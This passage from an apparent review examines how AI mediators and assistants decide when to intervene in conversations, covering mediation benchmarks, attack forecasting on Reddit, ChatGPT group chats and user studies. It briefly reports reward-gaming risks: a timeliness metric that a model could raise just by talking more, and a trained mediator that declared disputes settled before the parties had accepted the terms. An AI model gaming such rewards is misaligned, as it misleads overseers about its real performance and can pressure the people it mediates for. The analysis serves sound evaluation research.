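If the parties finish at 0.40 by themselves and at 0.58 with a mediator, the gain is 100 × 0.18/0.60 = 30, meaning the mediator has closed 30% of the gap to 1. When a mediator makes the outcome worse, the same drop lowers the score more if the parties were already close. Finishing at 0.35 instead of 0.40 gives a score of about −8, while finishing at 0.85 instead of 0.90 gives −50.

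### Frequent speakers score well on timeliness

The table shows averages over all the scenarios and conditions, with the models in order of consensus gain.

| Mediator | Speaks after | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Consensus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.6% of turns | 79.9 | 24.6 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6% | 80.9 | 24.6 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.1% | 75.8 | 23.1 | 31.9 |
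| Qwen3-235B | 20.8% | 76.4 | 24.6 | 30.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16.4% | 79.0 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| Nemotron-3-120B | 14.6% | 72.0 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Solar-Pro-3 | 32.3% | 84.6 | 16.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.1% | 84.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 |

The best mediator closed only about a third of the gap. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive, and stronger ones have come out since, so the best result may now be higher.

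Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B tied for the best timeliness and came last on consensus gain. They spoke much more often than the others. Across the eight models, timeliness correlates at 0.90 with how often a model speaks and at −0.28 with consensus gain.

The formula makes this almost inevitable. Timeliness resembles recall, with a penalty for delay, and the test has no counterpart to precision. A mediator that spoke after every turn would score 100. Even a mediator that ignored the conversation and spoke at random would do well. If it spoke after each turn with probability *q*, its average timeliness would be

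100 × [1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰) / 10*q*]

A mediator that spoke at random as often as Solar-Pro-3 does (*q* = 0.323) would score about 79, while Solar-Pro-3 scored 84.6. At GPT-5.4-mini's rate (*q* = 0.226), a random mediator would score about 68, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 79.9. The comparison is rough because neither model spreads its messages evenly over a conversation. But it suggests that most of each score comes from talking often, and that GPT-5.4-mini may be better than Solar-Pro-3 at choosing when to speak.

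Timeliness is also the least stable of the three scores. When the researchers replaced the judge with Qwen3-235B, the new judge's scores correlated with the original's at 0.79 for consensus gain but only 0.41 for timeliness, because judges differ on exactly when agreement fell.

This weakness would matter more in training than in ranking models. Microsoft Research proposes on its blog to use *ProMediate*'s metrics as rewards, so that agents learn when to speak. One of those metrics is how long an agent takes to speak after agreement falls, which a model could also shorten just by talking more.

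Speaking less isn't enough to make a model a good mediator. Nemotron-3-120B spoke least but ranked sixth. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-4-26B spoke about equally often, but their consensus gains differed by 11 points. Because the models differ in both what they say and when they say it, we can't tell from this comparison whether Solar-Pro-3 would have done better by speaking less.

Effectiveness tracks consensus gain much more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Part of this correlation arises because both are calculated from *S*. Effectiveness also counts the same progress more than once when a mediator speaks often. If a mediator speaks at turns 30 and 33 and agreement rises at turn 34, both messages count as effective.

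### When early or late intervention worked best

*SoCRATES* also examines when in a conversation interventions helped most. With reactive parties or rigid bargaining positions, effectiveness peaked early and then fell. With three parties or a long history, it rose towards the end. According to the paper, this is because a mediator has to calm people or reframe their demands before positions harden, while a complicated dispute benefits from a late summary. GPT-5.4-mini was most effective early in the conversation, and Qwen3-235B was most effective late. The weaker models' effectiveness stayed about the same throughout.

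The explanation is plausible, but the mediators chose when to step in, so the timing wasn't random. Parties with a long history to work through may start to agree late even without help, and a message sent at that point would seem to have caused the agreement. The jersey experiment guarded against this by marking the points in unmediated disputes where the model would have spoken, but there is no such baseline for effectiveness.

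A live mediator would also struggle to use the result because the analysis places each message by its position in the whole conversation, such as 30% of the way through. At turn 12, the mediator can't know whether the conversation will last 20 turns or 90. A designer could still draw a modest lesson from the result and lower the threshold early on if the parties are heated.

### Choosing only disputes that fail

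The researchers kept only scenarios that failed all three times, which ensured that a mediator had something to do. But a real mediator will also sit through conversations that need no help, where its hardest job is to stay quiet. A test made up of failing disputes gives it few chances to intervene unnecessarily. In Horvitz's framework, the test gives some idea of the benefit of a warranted intervention but almost none of the harm from an unwarranted one.

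The selection may also make the mediators look more effective than they are. A dispute that settles by itself 30% of the time has a 34% chance (0.7³) of failing to settle three times in a row. If the failed runs also serve as the baseline, a mediator that stayed silent would seem to resolve 30% of such disputes.

Only the original versions had to fail without a mediator first, so some of the 14 variants may settle unaided, especially those with accommodating parties. All eight models did worse with accommodating parties than on the originals. Qwen3-235B had the highest consensus gain on the originals, at about 56, but its gain fell by 66.8 points when the parties were accommodating and by 64.1 when they were competing. Both resulting gains are below zero, which means the parties ended up further apart than they would have without a mediator.

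With accommodating parties, some of that fall may come from the formula, which magnifies small losses when people nearly agree. The fall is still a reason not to choose a mediator by its average score. The results with competing parties also complicate *ProMediate*'s finding that hard disputes benefit most from an active mediator, because all eight models did worse with those parties.

### Consensus is not fairness or free choice

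The workshop seller's $95,000 deal would get a perfect consensus score. A mediator that prevented the sale by reminding her of her better offer would get a negative consensus gain. The score also doesn't measure whether a party was persuaded or just gave in to the mediator's tenth message, although self-determination depends on that difference.

*SoCRATES* acknowledges that it leaves out satisfaction, fair procedure, trust and emotional repair, which are harder to score reliably. But its simulations already include some of the information needed to assess them. Each simulated party has a fallback and a list of priorities, so a judge could check whether the final deal was better for both sides than walking away. None of the three scores uses this information.

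*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) counts a mediation as successful only if every simulated party accepts the result. It scores satisfaction separately, because people can accept a deal and still feel badly treated.

In the clinic example, the patient and her son may have no dispute, and if he answers every question, the record won't show any disagreement she has. *SoCRATES* can't test for this problem because its parties speak in a fixed order and nobody can take another's turn. Its healthcare scenarios are also nothing like an appointment, if the one about the hospital closure is typical.

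### Legal disputes in ProMediConv

*ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 972 real disputes in published Chinese books on mediation. The cases include quarrels between neighbours and disputes over unpaid wages and family land. Language models turned the written accounts into dialogues, with instructions to keep the original facts and outcome. In the test, other models play the parties, and the mediator being tested chooses from 11 strategies, such as asking one party to see the other's side or explaining the law.

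The test doesn't score the mediator's decision to intervene, because a separate model picks who speaks next. In the reconstructed dialogues, mediators make 8,774 of the 17,277 contributions, slightly more than half. A mediator who speaks that often is leading the conversation and hardly has to decide when to step in.

The test measures time only by how many turns the mediator takes, and fewer is better. Wei and colleagues show how this can mislead with a case in which Mr Li's cats attack Mrs Qiu while she is walking her dog, and she wants him to pay her medical costs. Two AI mediators both reach an agreement and receive full marks for it, one in 14 turns and the other in 12. The second looks more efficient, but it declares the matter settled before Mr Li and Mrs Qiu have properly accepted the terms, which Wei and colleagues call a short-cut resolution.

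To catch this, they track each party's attitude on a four-step scale:

- 0: denies any responsibility
- 1: accepts some of the facts
- 2: negotiates over details
- 3: accepts the resolution

A new measure, mean attribute difference, averages the change from each party's first state to its last. In the slower mediation, both parties move from 0 to 3, so the average is 3. In the faster mediation, it is 1.5.

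Wei and colleagues trained a mediator with a reward for resolving disputes, and it resolved 91% of them, more than any other system they tested. But it moved the parties' attitudes by 0.99 steps on average, less than the 1.09 steps of the best untrained system. They attributed the smaller shift to the reward, which took no account of attitudes.

The new measure is also biased, because it treats acceptance as progress. If the cats had belonged to someone else, Mr Li would have been right to deny responsibility throughout, and the mediator would have scored nothing for him. Training a mediator on this measure would reward it for talking innocent people into paying.

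### How simulated parties differ from people

All of these results depend on the models behaving enough like people in a dispute, which the researchers partly checked. Human raters gave *ProMediate*'s conversations 4.35 out of 5 for naturalness. For *SoCRATES*, raters compared pairs of conversations in which one party had a higher setting for emotional reactivity, and with DeepSeek-V3.2 they identified the more reactive party 87% of the time. So the setting works, but a party could still sound natural and suitably angry while reacting to a mediator in a way that no person would.

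Direct comparisons with people are less encouraging. Kwon and colleagues had three models play out the jersey dispute. They found that people usually establish the facts before making proposals and concessions, while most of the models opened with proposals and conceded earlier. The models were also more rigid than people, with GPT-4o mini tending to escalate and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always calming things down. Kwon and colleagues also found, in their related study of four models, that anger followed a more uniform course in simulated disputes than in human ones.

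These differences could distort any conclusion about timing. If simulated parties skip working out what happened, an early proposal from the mediator does them no harm, but two people who are still arguing about whether the seller sent the wrong jersey may find the same proposal premature. The models that play the parties in *ProMediate* and *SoCRATES* are newer than the ones Kwon and colleagues tested, so they may behave more like people, but someone would have to check.

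In *SoCRATES*, DeepSeek-V3.2 plays the parties, judges their agreement and is one of the eight mediators, which might favour mediators that write the way it does. The researchers therefore repeated part of the test with Qwen3-235B as the parties. The three mediators they tried kept much the same strengths and weaknesses, although their scores changed. This makes it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one model, but the two models could share a quirk, such as taking a mediator's suggestions too readily.

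Above all, simulated parties are a poor guide to the harm an unnecessary intervention can do. A person who gets an unnecessary message may feel embarrassed, lose trust in the mediator or resent the other party for needing its help. A model playing a party has no relationship that continues after the session. The format also hides some of the harm, because the mediator's message in *ProMediate* and *SoCRATES* always arrives between two finished turns, so nobody can lose their thread mid-sentence, as one woman did beside the robot Kip1.

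## Systems in use: warnings in online discussions and assistants in group chats

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Moderators remove rude or hostile comments, so researchers have thousands of arguments with a record of which ones turned nasty. Researchers at Cornell University use these arguments in a task called Conversations Gone Awry, in which a model has to predict a personal attack before it happens.

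### Forecasting a personal attack

An ordinary toxicity filter evaluates a comment after someone has written it. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, introduced a forecasting model that processes a discussion from the beginning and, after each comment, estimates the probability that an attack is coming. They left open how early a warning must come for a moderator to use it.

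The model raises an alarm the first time its estimate passes a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.55 and the estimates after four comments are 0.30, 0.48, 0.66 and 0.41. The alarm goes off after the third comment and counts as the model's prediction, even though the estimate then falls back below the cutoff. If the fourth comment is an apology and the discussion ends politely, this is a false alarm.

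Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, compared 13 models on the same test. For each model, they tried cutoffs on a separate set of conversations and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed attack as equally bad, which in Horvitz's terms assumes that B equals C. The most accurate model, Google's Gemma2 9B, classified 71% of conversations correctly. It caught 76% of the attacks, on average about four comments ahead, and raised a false alarm in 34% of the conversations that stayed civil. All 13 models are small by current standards, so a newer one might do better.

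Half of the test conversations end in an attack, but a real mediator would rarely see so high a share. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations did, and the model's error rates stayed the same. The model would catch 38 of the 50 and raise about 325 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct, compared with about seven in ten on the test. A mediator that uses a cutoff from the test without adjusting it for the lower rate of attacks will interrupt far too often.

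### When a tense conversation recovers

Some of the false alarms come from conversations that really were tense and then calmed down. The models are badly prepared for these because the data record only how each conversation ended, so researchers train them to predict the last comment from everything before it. The models learn to recognise when a fight is about to break out, but not how arguments cool off.

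In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) had nine volunteers do the same task as a game. The volunteers revealed a conversation one comment at a time and had to raise an alarm before any attack appeared. By the second round, they were about as accurate as Gemma2. They raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample, but missed more attacks.

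The volunteers raised their alarms at lower levels of tension than the model did (0.61 against 0.72, by the model's own estimate), which suggests they weren't waiting for stronger signs of trouble. They seem to have been more selective about which tense moments to act on. The estimated tension fell immediately after 61% of the model's alarms but only 24% of theirs.

Kim and colleagues tried to make the forecaster less quick to raise an alarm. When its estimate passes the cutoff, a language model writes ten possible next replies, and the forecaster rates the conversation again with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the estimate back under the cutoff, the system holds back the alarm and waits for the real reply. The real replies after held-back alarms tended to use phrases such as "I would argue" or to ask what someone meant by a word, while those after alarms that went through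 more often contained phrases like "people like you".

| Forecaster | Precision | Recall | False alarms among civil conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 | 69.1% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
| Gemma2, waiting when recovery looks likely | 72.1% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Gemma2 with a higher cutoff and no waiting | 71.5% | 66.8% | 26.7% |
| Volunteers, second round (84 conversations) | 75.9% | 55.6% | 15.6% |

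Accuracy stayed at 70.9% when the model learned to wait, because waiting added about as many missed attacks as it removed false alarms. Half the conversations in that test end in an attack. The tradeoff is much better where attacks are rare. With 50 attacks per 1,000 conversations, waiting would remove about 72 false alarms and add about four missed attacks.

Most of this improvement is available without any simulation, though. Raising the cutoff gives the same rate of false alarms and catches only 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks. (Kim and colleagues picked that cutoff using the test data, which a designer couldn't do, so the real advantage of waiting may be somewhat larger.)

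A mediator can also withdraw an alarm. Tran and colleagues measured how often each model raised an alarm and then dropped it by the end of the conversation. Mistral 7B dropped an alarm correctly in 8.1% of all test conversations and wrongly, with an attack still to come, in 5.2%. For Gemma2 the figures were 8.4% and 6.6%. Withdrawing an alarm is much more useful for a mediator that shows a coloured light, which can go back to green, than for one that has already interrupted somebody.

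These forecasts also cover only rising anger. They would miss the son in the clinic who answers every question for his mother in a kind voice, and the workshop seller who politely agrees to lose $5,000. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly studied how to transfer such models to new settings, so even a mediator that only had to spot rising anger would need to be tested again in a clinic.

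### What Reddit users did with private warnings

Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, put an early forecasting model into a browser extension called ConvoWizard and gave it to people who were already arguing on Change My View. When a user pressed "reply", the extension showed a warning if the estimated risk was above 0.55. It then rated the draft every five seconds, showing red if the draft seemed likely to raise the tension and green if it seemed likely to lower it. Only the person writing could see the warning and ratings. The messages mentioned "tension" and avoided blaming anyone or telling the user what to do.

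Forty-seven people used ConvoWizard for a month and filled in a survey. Fourteen of them also completed a two-month experiment in which the extension turned on or off at random for each post they replied to. Chang and colleagues then compared 334 pairs of replies, each pair written by the same person at the same level of risk.

| Replies in tense conversations | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
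| Average time spent drafting | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

All three differences were statistically significant, and none appeared in calm conversations, where people saw no warning. The estimated risk of a draft also tended to rise as people wrote without a warning and to fall when they had one, but both trends were very weak.

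The falling risk is poor evidence that people became more civil, because the model that calculated it also controlled the colours they were watching. One participant "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange". Another avoided words such as "you" that seemed to trigger the warning, whether or not the message was confrontational. Some of these edits probably made replies kinder, but others may only have lowered the calculated risk. The extra time and the questions are more convincing evidence, since ConvoWizard didn't display either. Chang and colleagues did not measure how the other person responded, so we don't know from this study whether the arguments went any better.

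In the survey, 77% of respondents found the warnings at least somewhat useful, and 54% thought ConvoWizard had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. The respondents had volunteered for a study of civility, so they were probably more receptive than most Reddit users.

Their main complaint was false alarms, which 62% called a common problem, while 34% said the same of missed cases. "It seemed to say everything was in danger of tension," one wrote. That isn't surprising, because when Tran and colleagues later tested the same kind of model, CRAFT, on a larger collection, it raised false alarms in 55.5% of civil conversations. They chose their own cutoff, so ConvoWizard's rate may have been different. Another participant stopped paying attention to the feedback on drafts because it kept changing, and suspected they were therefore ignoring it when it was right.

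The technique is also used commercially. Nextdoor (2022), a social network for neighbours, announced a reminder shown before someone comments on a thread that its model expects to become heated. The announcement gives no rate of false alarms or missed cases. Nextdoor reports that people edited or withheld their post over 34% of the time after seeing its older reminders, but those respond to offensive wording the user has already typed.

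### Private warnings and shared ones

ConvoWizard gives a rough idea of how much a private warning burdens the person who receives it. In tense conversations, people spent about 15 seconds longer on a reply, and nobody else saw the warning. With a burden that small, Horvitz's formula would allow a warning at quite a low probability. But the complaints suggest that each false alarm also makes the next warning easier to ignore, and a designer has to include that effect in C.

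A warning that both people see needs a higher threshold than a private note because it has greater drawbacks from the start. If ChatGPT or a robot tells two people that their conversation is becoming tense, the one who spoke last will probably take it as a reproach, and the other may treat it as a ruling in their favour. A false alarm also gives both people the idea that they are quarrelling. Jung and colleagues' robot made teams more aware of conflict when it responded to a personal attack, and a shared warning could well do the same.

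The private note has a drawback: the other person cannot correct it. Suppose the extension rates a joke as hostile and warns the reader. The reader then writes a careful, formal answer to someone who was only being friendly, and the joker doesn't know why. If the warning had appeared in a shared chat, the joker could have explained in one line. The joker also doesn't know that the reader revised the polite reply several times with a machine's guidance.

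This matters more in a negotiation than in a debate about politics. If only the second buyer has such a tool, he can press the workshop seller just as hard in a more pleasant tone, and she may find him harder to refuse. A mediator that serves both parties should therefore offer private warnings to both. Chang and colleagues at least made sure that the whole forum knew about their tool. The moderators pinned an announcement explaining the study, and any member, including those who never installed the extension, could ask questions or object there.

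Private feedback can also help someone who wants a fight, since a troll could try to make the background turn red. The researchers checked each applicant's posting history for this reason. A mediator between two specific people can't screen them so easily. An angry ex-husband, for example, might learn how far he can go before it reacts.

### ChatGPT in group chats

OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a shared chat that up to 20 people could join by link. The general-purpose assistant in the chat, which ran on GPT-5.1 Auto, followed the conversation and decided from context whether to respond or stay quiet. It could also react with an emoji, which takes much less of a group's attention than a paragraph. OpenAI piloted the feature in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan starting on November 13, 2025, and extended it worldwide a week later.

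OpenAI mostly intended ChatGPT's group chats for tasks such as planning dinners and designing gardens, but it also suggested using ChatGPT as an "impartial referee" in a friendly debate. Users could mention ChatGPT by name to make it answer, give it instructions for each chat, mute notifications, or leave. ChatGPT did not use anyone's personal memory from other chats, so it could not bring up something one person had told it in private. Members could remove one another, but nobody could remove the chat's creator. These rules are harmless among friends planning a trip, but they would let one person remove the other during a dispute.

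Independent reports of when ChatGPT joins a group chat are anecdotal. A reviewer for Make Tech Easier exchanged greetings with friends without interruption, but at other times ChatGPT joined in uninvited. TechRadar's *ChatGPT enters the group chat globally* describes it as staying out of an argument about dinner unless someone brings it in. OpenAI's description contains no such rule, so this was at most a tendency.

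The Make Tech Easier reviewer found a setting that made ChatGPT respond only when someone mentioned it. This prevents uninvited interruptions, but the assistant also won't step in when nobody thinks to ask, such as when a seller has forgotten her other offer.

In *ChatGPT Has Entered the Chat*, from the media company Every, one staff member calls the length of ChatGPT's messages overwhelming in a group. Long messages take more of everyone's time, so an assistant that writes them needs a higher threshold for stepping in, even if it is just as good at choosing its moment. Every's chief executive wants a way to talk to the other humans without involving ChatGPT. Two students at Delft had managed this with the robot Pepper by switching to their native language. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted when group chats launched that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one-on-one.

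OpenAI soon ended the experiment. According to its *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, users could no longer create or join a group chat from July 9, 2026, and existing ones would later become read-only. OpenAI says it wants to keep the product simple while it looks for other ways to make ChatGPT collaborative. Neither the launch post nor the retirement notice reports how often ChatGPT spoke when a group wanted it quiet, or stayed quiet when the group needed it, so we can't tell from them whether bad timing contributed to the decision.

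OpenAI still offers a narrower version of the same choice at work. Its *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe agents in the messaging service Slack that can answer relevant follow-up messages once someone has mentioned them. The person who builds the agent decides whether it may do this or must wait for a mention each time, so a colleague may have chosen the setting for the people in the conversation.

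### Assistants in meetings

Most meeting assistants avoid having to decide when to step in by waiting for a request. *ChatMuse* (2026) describes both Copilot in Microsoft Teams and Zoom's AI Companion as reactive in this way. Facilitator, another Teams assistant, also posts reminders without being asked, recapping decisions and open questions in the meeting chat halfway through and shortly before the end. Their timing depends only on the clock, so Facilitator doesn't have to judge the mood of the meeting, but it may post one in the middle of an argument.

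Microsoft (2026) announced a more ambitious feature in June and was still revising its timeline in November. With this feature, Facilitator can search the web and post the answer in the chat when someone asks a factual question and nobody responds. TechRadar's *Microsoft Teams has a slightly creepy new feature* reports that the feature will be off by default and that the listening it requires has worried some observers.

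A cautious mediator could sensibly borrow this rule. Waiting to see whether anyone answers gives people the first chance to solve the problem, much as Kim and colleagues' system waits for a reply that might calm things down. A written answer in a side chat also doesn't interrupt anyone. In the clinic, the mediator would wait for a while after the doctor's question and offer help only if neither the patient nor her son answers, though this would still fail a patient whose son always answers at once.

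Microsoft evaluated Facilitator with manual and automatic tests on its own internal data, which outsiders can't repeat.

### Do assistants speak too soon?

A university test, *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring what the companies' launch announcements leave out. In it, 89 people held 35 typed conversations in groups of two to four, about research or about plans for a trip or an event. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a hotel price. Each group member then marked the best moment for a message, the range of turns in which it would have been acceptable, or that it should not appear at all.

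They all picked the same turn as the best moment for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one turn that everybody found acceptable. This is encouraging for a mediator that has to suit two people, at least when the two are on good terms.

The researchers then gave the messages to 15 AI models, in 28 configurations, and had each decide where they belonged.

| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's best turn | Fell in someone's acceptable range |
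|---|---|---|
| Models, after reading the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When the models decided live, they placed 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun and only 1% after every range had ended. The human outsiders were too early 39.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that people do better than models holds for the average model but not for the best configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash, which matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time, well above the outsiders' rate.

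The task is difficult partly because the participants knew how their conversation had gone when they marked the best turn, while anyone deciding live has to guess. But missing information can't be the whole explanation, because letting the models see five turns ahead raised their score only to 22.4%. Wang and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that about 93% of the justifications for speaking cited only the message's relevance to the current turn. Hardly any addressed whether a later moment might be better.

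Like *SoCRATES*, the test includes few cases that call for no intervention. The participants wrote the messages because they expected them to help, and only 44 of their 1,091 judgments were that a message should not appear. The groups were also friendly, and a hotel price posted at the wrong time does little harm.

Even so, confusing relevance with timing would hurt the workshop seller. Her $100,000 offer becomes relevant as soon as the second buyer names a price. A mediator that reasoned like these models would probably remind her then, early in the afternoon, when she still remembers the offer. By the time she is tired and about to sign, it may not remind her again, because it did so recently and has a rule against repeating itself.

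## What people say they would accept

The people in Wang and colleagues' test judged where a message belonged in a conversation they had just had. Studies of whether people would accept an AI mediator often have to rely on hypothetical conversations. A researcher describes a scene or shows a sketch of a device, and people say what the AI should do.

### Robots that witness a fight

*Should Delivery Robots Intervene if They Witness Civilian or Police Violence?* (Seassau, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments about a robot that comes across violence in the street. The first, with 80 participants, was about whether the robot should intervene, and the second, with 100, was about how. They covered verbal and physical violence, civilian and police aggressors, and wheeled and humanoid robots.

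Participants agreed more with a human stepping in than with a robot doing so, although they often thought the robot would be more effective. Apparently they don't think that being effective entitles a machine to intervene. Horvitz's formula has no separate term for whether the machine is entitled to act. A designer could count people's objection to a machine as part of the cost, C, or follow Tang and colleagues and forbid the machine to act without permission. The objection may be weaker for a mediator than for the delivery robot, which nobody in the street had invited, because the parties have usually agreed to the mediator's presence.

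Filming was one of the strategies participants preferred. It creates evidence without requiring the robot to work out who started the fight. It would be much less suitable in a clinic, where a camera that starts recording when a son talks over his mother would also record her medical history.

Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, put four dilemmas on posters at a public event in Karlsruhe, Germany. One poster read, in translation, "Two children begin fighting during recess. Staff not visible." Visitors decided whether a Nao robot should separate the children immediately or call a teacher, and wrote the possible consequences on a note whose colour showed their choice. The researchers collected 65 notes in all, but could not count the votes because visitors used the colours inconsistently.

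The notes are still useful because they include people's reasons. When a child ran into traffic, many visitors wanted the robot to act at once. They were more hesitant about the children at school, who might only have been playing roughly, and suggested that the robot watch, give a verbal warning or fetch an adult. Mital and colleagues conclude that people consider both the danger and the robot's ability to understand what it sees. A designer would call these the benefit of stepping in and the probability that it is warranted.

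The poster didn't offer watching or giving a verbal warning as options, so a reliable vote count would have missed them. Another poster showed an elderly woman struggling to find change while a queue waited behind her. The robot could help her pay or ask other customers to help. Neither option had the robot ask the woman what she wanted, so a visitor who believed in self-determination had no option that matched that belief.

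### When nobody needs a mediator

For *What Could a Social Mediator Robot Do?*, Weisswange and colleagues picked 25 clips from video-sharing sites, including some film scenes, instead of inventing dilemmas. They spent two days discussing when a mediator would help and what it should do. The groups in the clips ranged from two people to more than 30.

The researchers identified six roles for a mediator: running discussions, resolving conflicts, coaching teams, including people who are left out, introducing strangers, and balancing unequal power. Balancing unequal power fits the clinic best. The researchers suggest that a mediator whom people see as neutral could point out domineering behaviour without upsetting the person responsible. The son might still be upset, and the older people who watched Georgia Tech's robot correct a patient found it judgmental.

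In some clips, the mediator let a conflict continue, kept bystanders from joining in, and held a debriefing afterwards. An AI mediator could likewise stay out of an argument and offer to go over it later. Weisswange and colleagues accept that the people involved may be best placed to resolve some conflicts, and they leave the question of when best to step in to future research.

We can't tell from the clips how often a conversation needs a mediator. Each clip had to show either mediation or a change in the group, such as the start of a conflict, which would exclude an uneventful family dinner. It is also hard to tell from 30 to 60 seconds whether people would have made up on their own. The researchers were judging other people's quarrels, and someone in one of the clips might have found the mediator a nuisance.

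### Offers that people can refuse

*Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* describes a study in which twelve university students tried a mediator before discussing what they wanted from one. In four groups of three, they played a technical specialist, a business specialist and a designer preparing to pitch a product to investors. Each group had 15 minutes to divide ten resource points among the three fields, and the students' instructions gave them conflicting priorities.

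A chatbot called Spritz read the ten most recent messages and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for people understanding a term differently and one for people wanting different things. If either score reached 0.7, Spritz paused the group's discussion, questioned the members privately and posted an anonymous summary of their views. This happened about twice per session. The researchers chose the 0.7 threshold without calibrating it, and they report that participants disputed the timing.

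In a 30-minute workshop afterwards, students said Spritz organised their discussion and eased the tension of disagreeing. One thought an AI could make people more willing to concede. That would help two colleagues who are stuck because neither wants to lose face, but it could hurt the workshop seller, who is already about to concede too much. Another student said the private questions had strengthened the arguments for her position. They may have helped her explain herself, or made her harder to persuade, which was also a worry with the first version of Bergen and Kraus's preparatory AI.

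Some students wanted a future version of the AI to give advice and challenge the team's ideas, but they weren't sure it would have the standing to do so. One argued that an AI can't take responsibility for what it says, so the team shouldn't treat it as a member. An AI seems neutral partly because it has nothing at stake, but a deadlocked team can dismiss its advice for the same reason.

The researchers conclude that a mediator should offer help, such as a summary or an explanation of a term, and let the team accept, postpone or refuse it. They also recommend letting members review, change or withhold the AI's version of their private remarks before the group sees it. They based both recommendations on what students said and did not test a version of Spritz that followed them.

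Control over private remarks matters even more when only two people are talking, because an anonymous summary can't hide who said what. If the mediator announces that someone would like more time to answer, the son will know that his mother complained, so she should see the message first and be able to stop it.

An offer of help is an intervention too, but it is less disruptive than an unrequested summary, so the mediator can use a lower threshold for it. Frequent offers would still be irritating. The patient may refuse an offer because her son is watching, so the mediator should make it privately.

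### What older people, patients and doctors ask for

*The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, by Respess, Blalock and Lobaton, describes a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family care partners met Sava, a Pepper robot set up for conversation and emotional support. Nearly all of those interviewed thought such robots could be valuable companions for lonely older people, but many worried that a robot would use patronising or infantilising language.

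Sava is a companion, so the pilot doesn't show whether people would let a robot interrupt a relative. The worry about patronising language is probably more serious for a mediator, because a robot that talks down to the patient would do so in front of her son and her doctor. A better threshold for stepping in wouldn't solve this, since even a well-timed remark can be patronising.

When asked what they would change about how patients and doctors communicate, some patients suggested technology that would monitor a conversation as it happened or act as a digital advocate for the patient, though the question didn't mention AI. *Treat everyone fair, respect each other, no matter what race, now repeat* (Casanova-Perez, Bascom and colleagues, 2024) reports these interviews with 25 adults in the United States, nearly all of whom identified as belonging to a racial, ethnic, sexual or gender minority.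 The interviewers asked the question after participants had described discrimination in their own appointments.

Sixteen of the 25 participants wanted a way to give doctors feedback. Many feared that the doctor would treat them worse at the next visit, and most preferred to stay anonymous. One said of criticising a doctor, "I'd be scared honestly." A live warning can't be anonymous, though, because the doctor knows who is in the room. The interviews date from 2020, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the participants' average age was 31. They had also just recalled their bad appointments, which may have made a digital advocate sound more attractive.

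Clinicians in *Battling Bias in Primary Care Encounters* also proposed live digital nudges about their own behaviour towards patients, but worried about distraction, busy schedules and privacy. In *Making Hidden Bias Visible*, Rizvi, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2022) showed early designs to primary care providers, who preferred tools that were efficient, private and sensitive to context.

Bascom, Casanova-Perez and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Communication Feedback Systems To Reduce Healthcare Providers’ Implicit Biases*, showed 24 providers three kinds of design. One was a nudge during the visit, such as a smartwatch alert or a change in the room's lighting. The others were a dashboard of how the provider had communicated in past visits and a guided reflection between visits. For each design, interviewers asked questions such as "What works or does not work for you?" Providers wanted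 the dashboard, with personal tips on how to improve.

A dashboard that combines many visits would protect the patient's anonymity and let the doctor concentrate, but it wouldn't help a patient whose doctor is talking over her during the current visit. The doctors might also have answered differently about a device that corrected someone else. A doctor who doesn't want a buzzing watch might welcome a mediator that quietened the son. None of these studies interviewed the relatives who come to appointments.

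*A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025) summarises an experiment by Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who asked patients about an AI that replaces the doctor, an AI whose recommendations a doctor checks, and a doctor without AI. Patients expected both kinds of AI to create a communication barrier and expected the most benefit from seeing a doctor without AI. People with an acute illness were more positive about the AI whose recommendations a doctor checks. This experiment is less directly relevant to mediation because patients were judging a source of medical advice, and they might feel differently about an AI that only helps them talk to their doctor.

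*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports a much larger survey about an AI scribe, which listens to appointments and takes notes but doesn't join in. Of the 9,171 patients contacted, 1,893 replied, or about 21%, and they were not representative of the clinic's patients. So many people didn't reply that the result could be far from the true figure. If, hypothetically, 70% of those who replied had approved, the approval rate among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 14% to 94%. Even patients who are happy for an AI to take notes may not want it to speak during the appointment.

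### Imagined scenes have no false alarms

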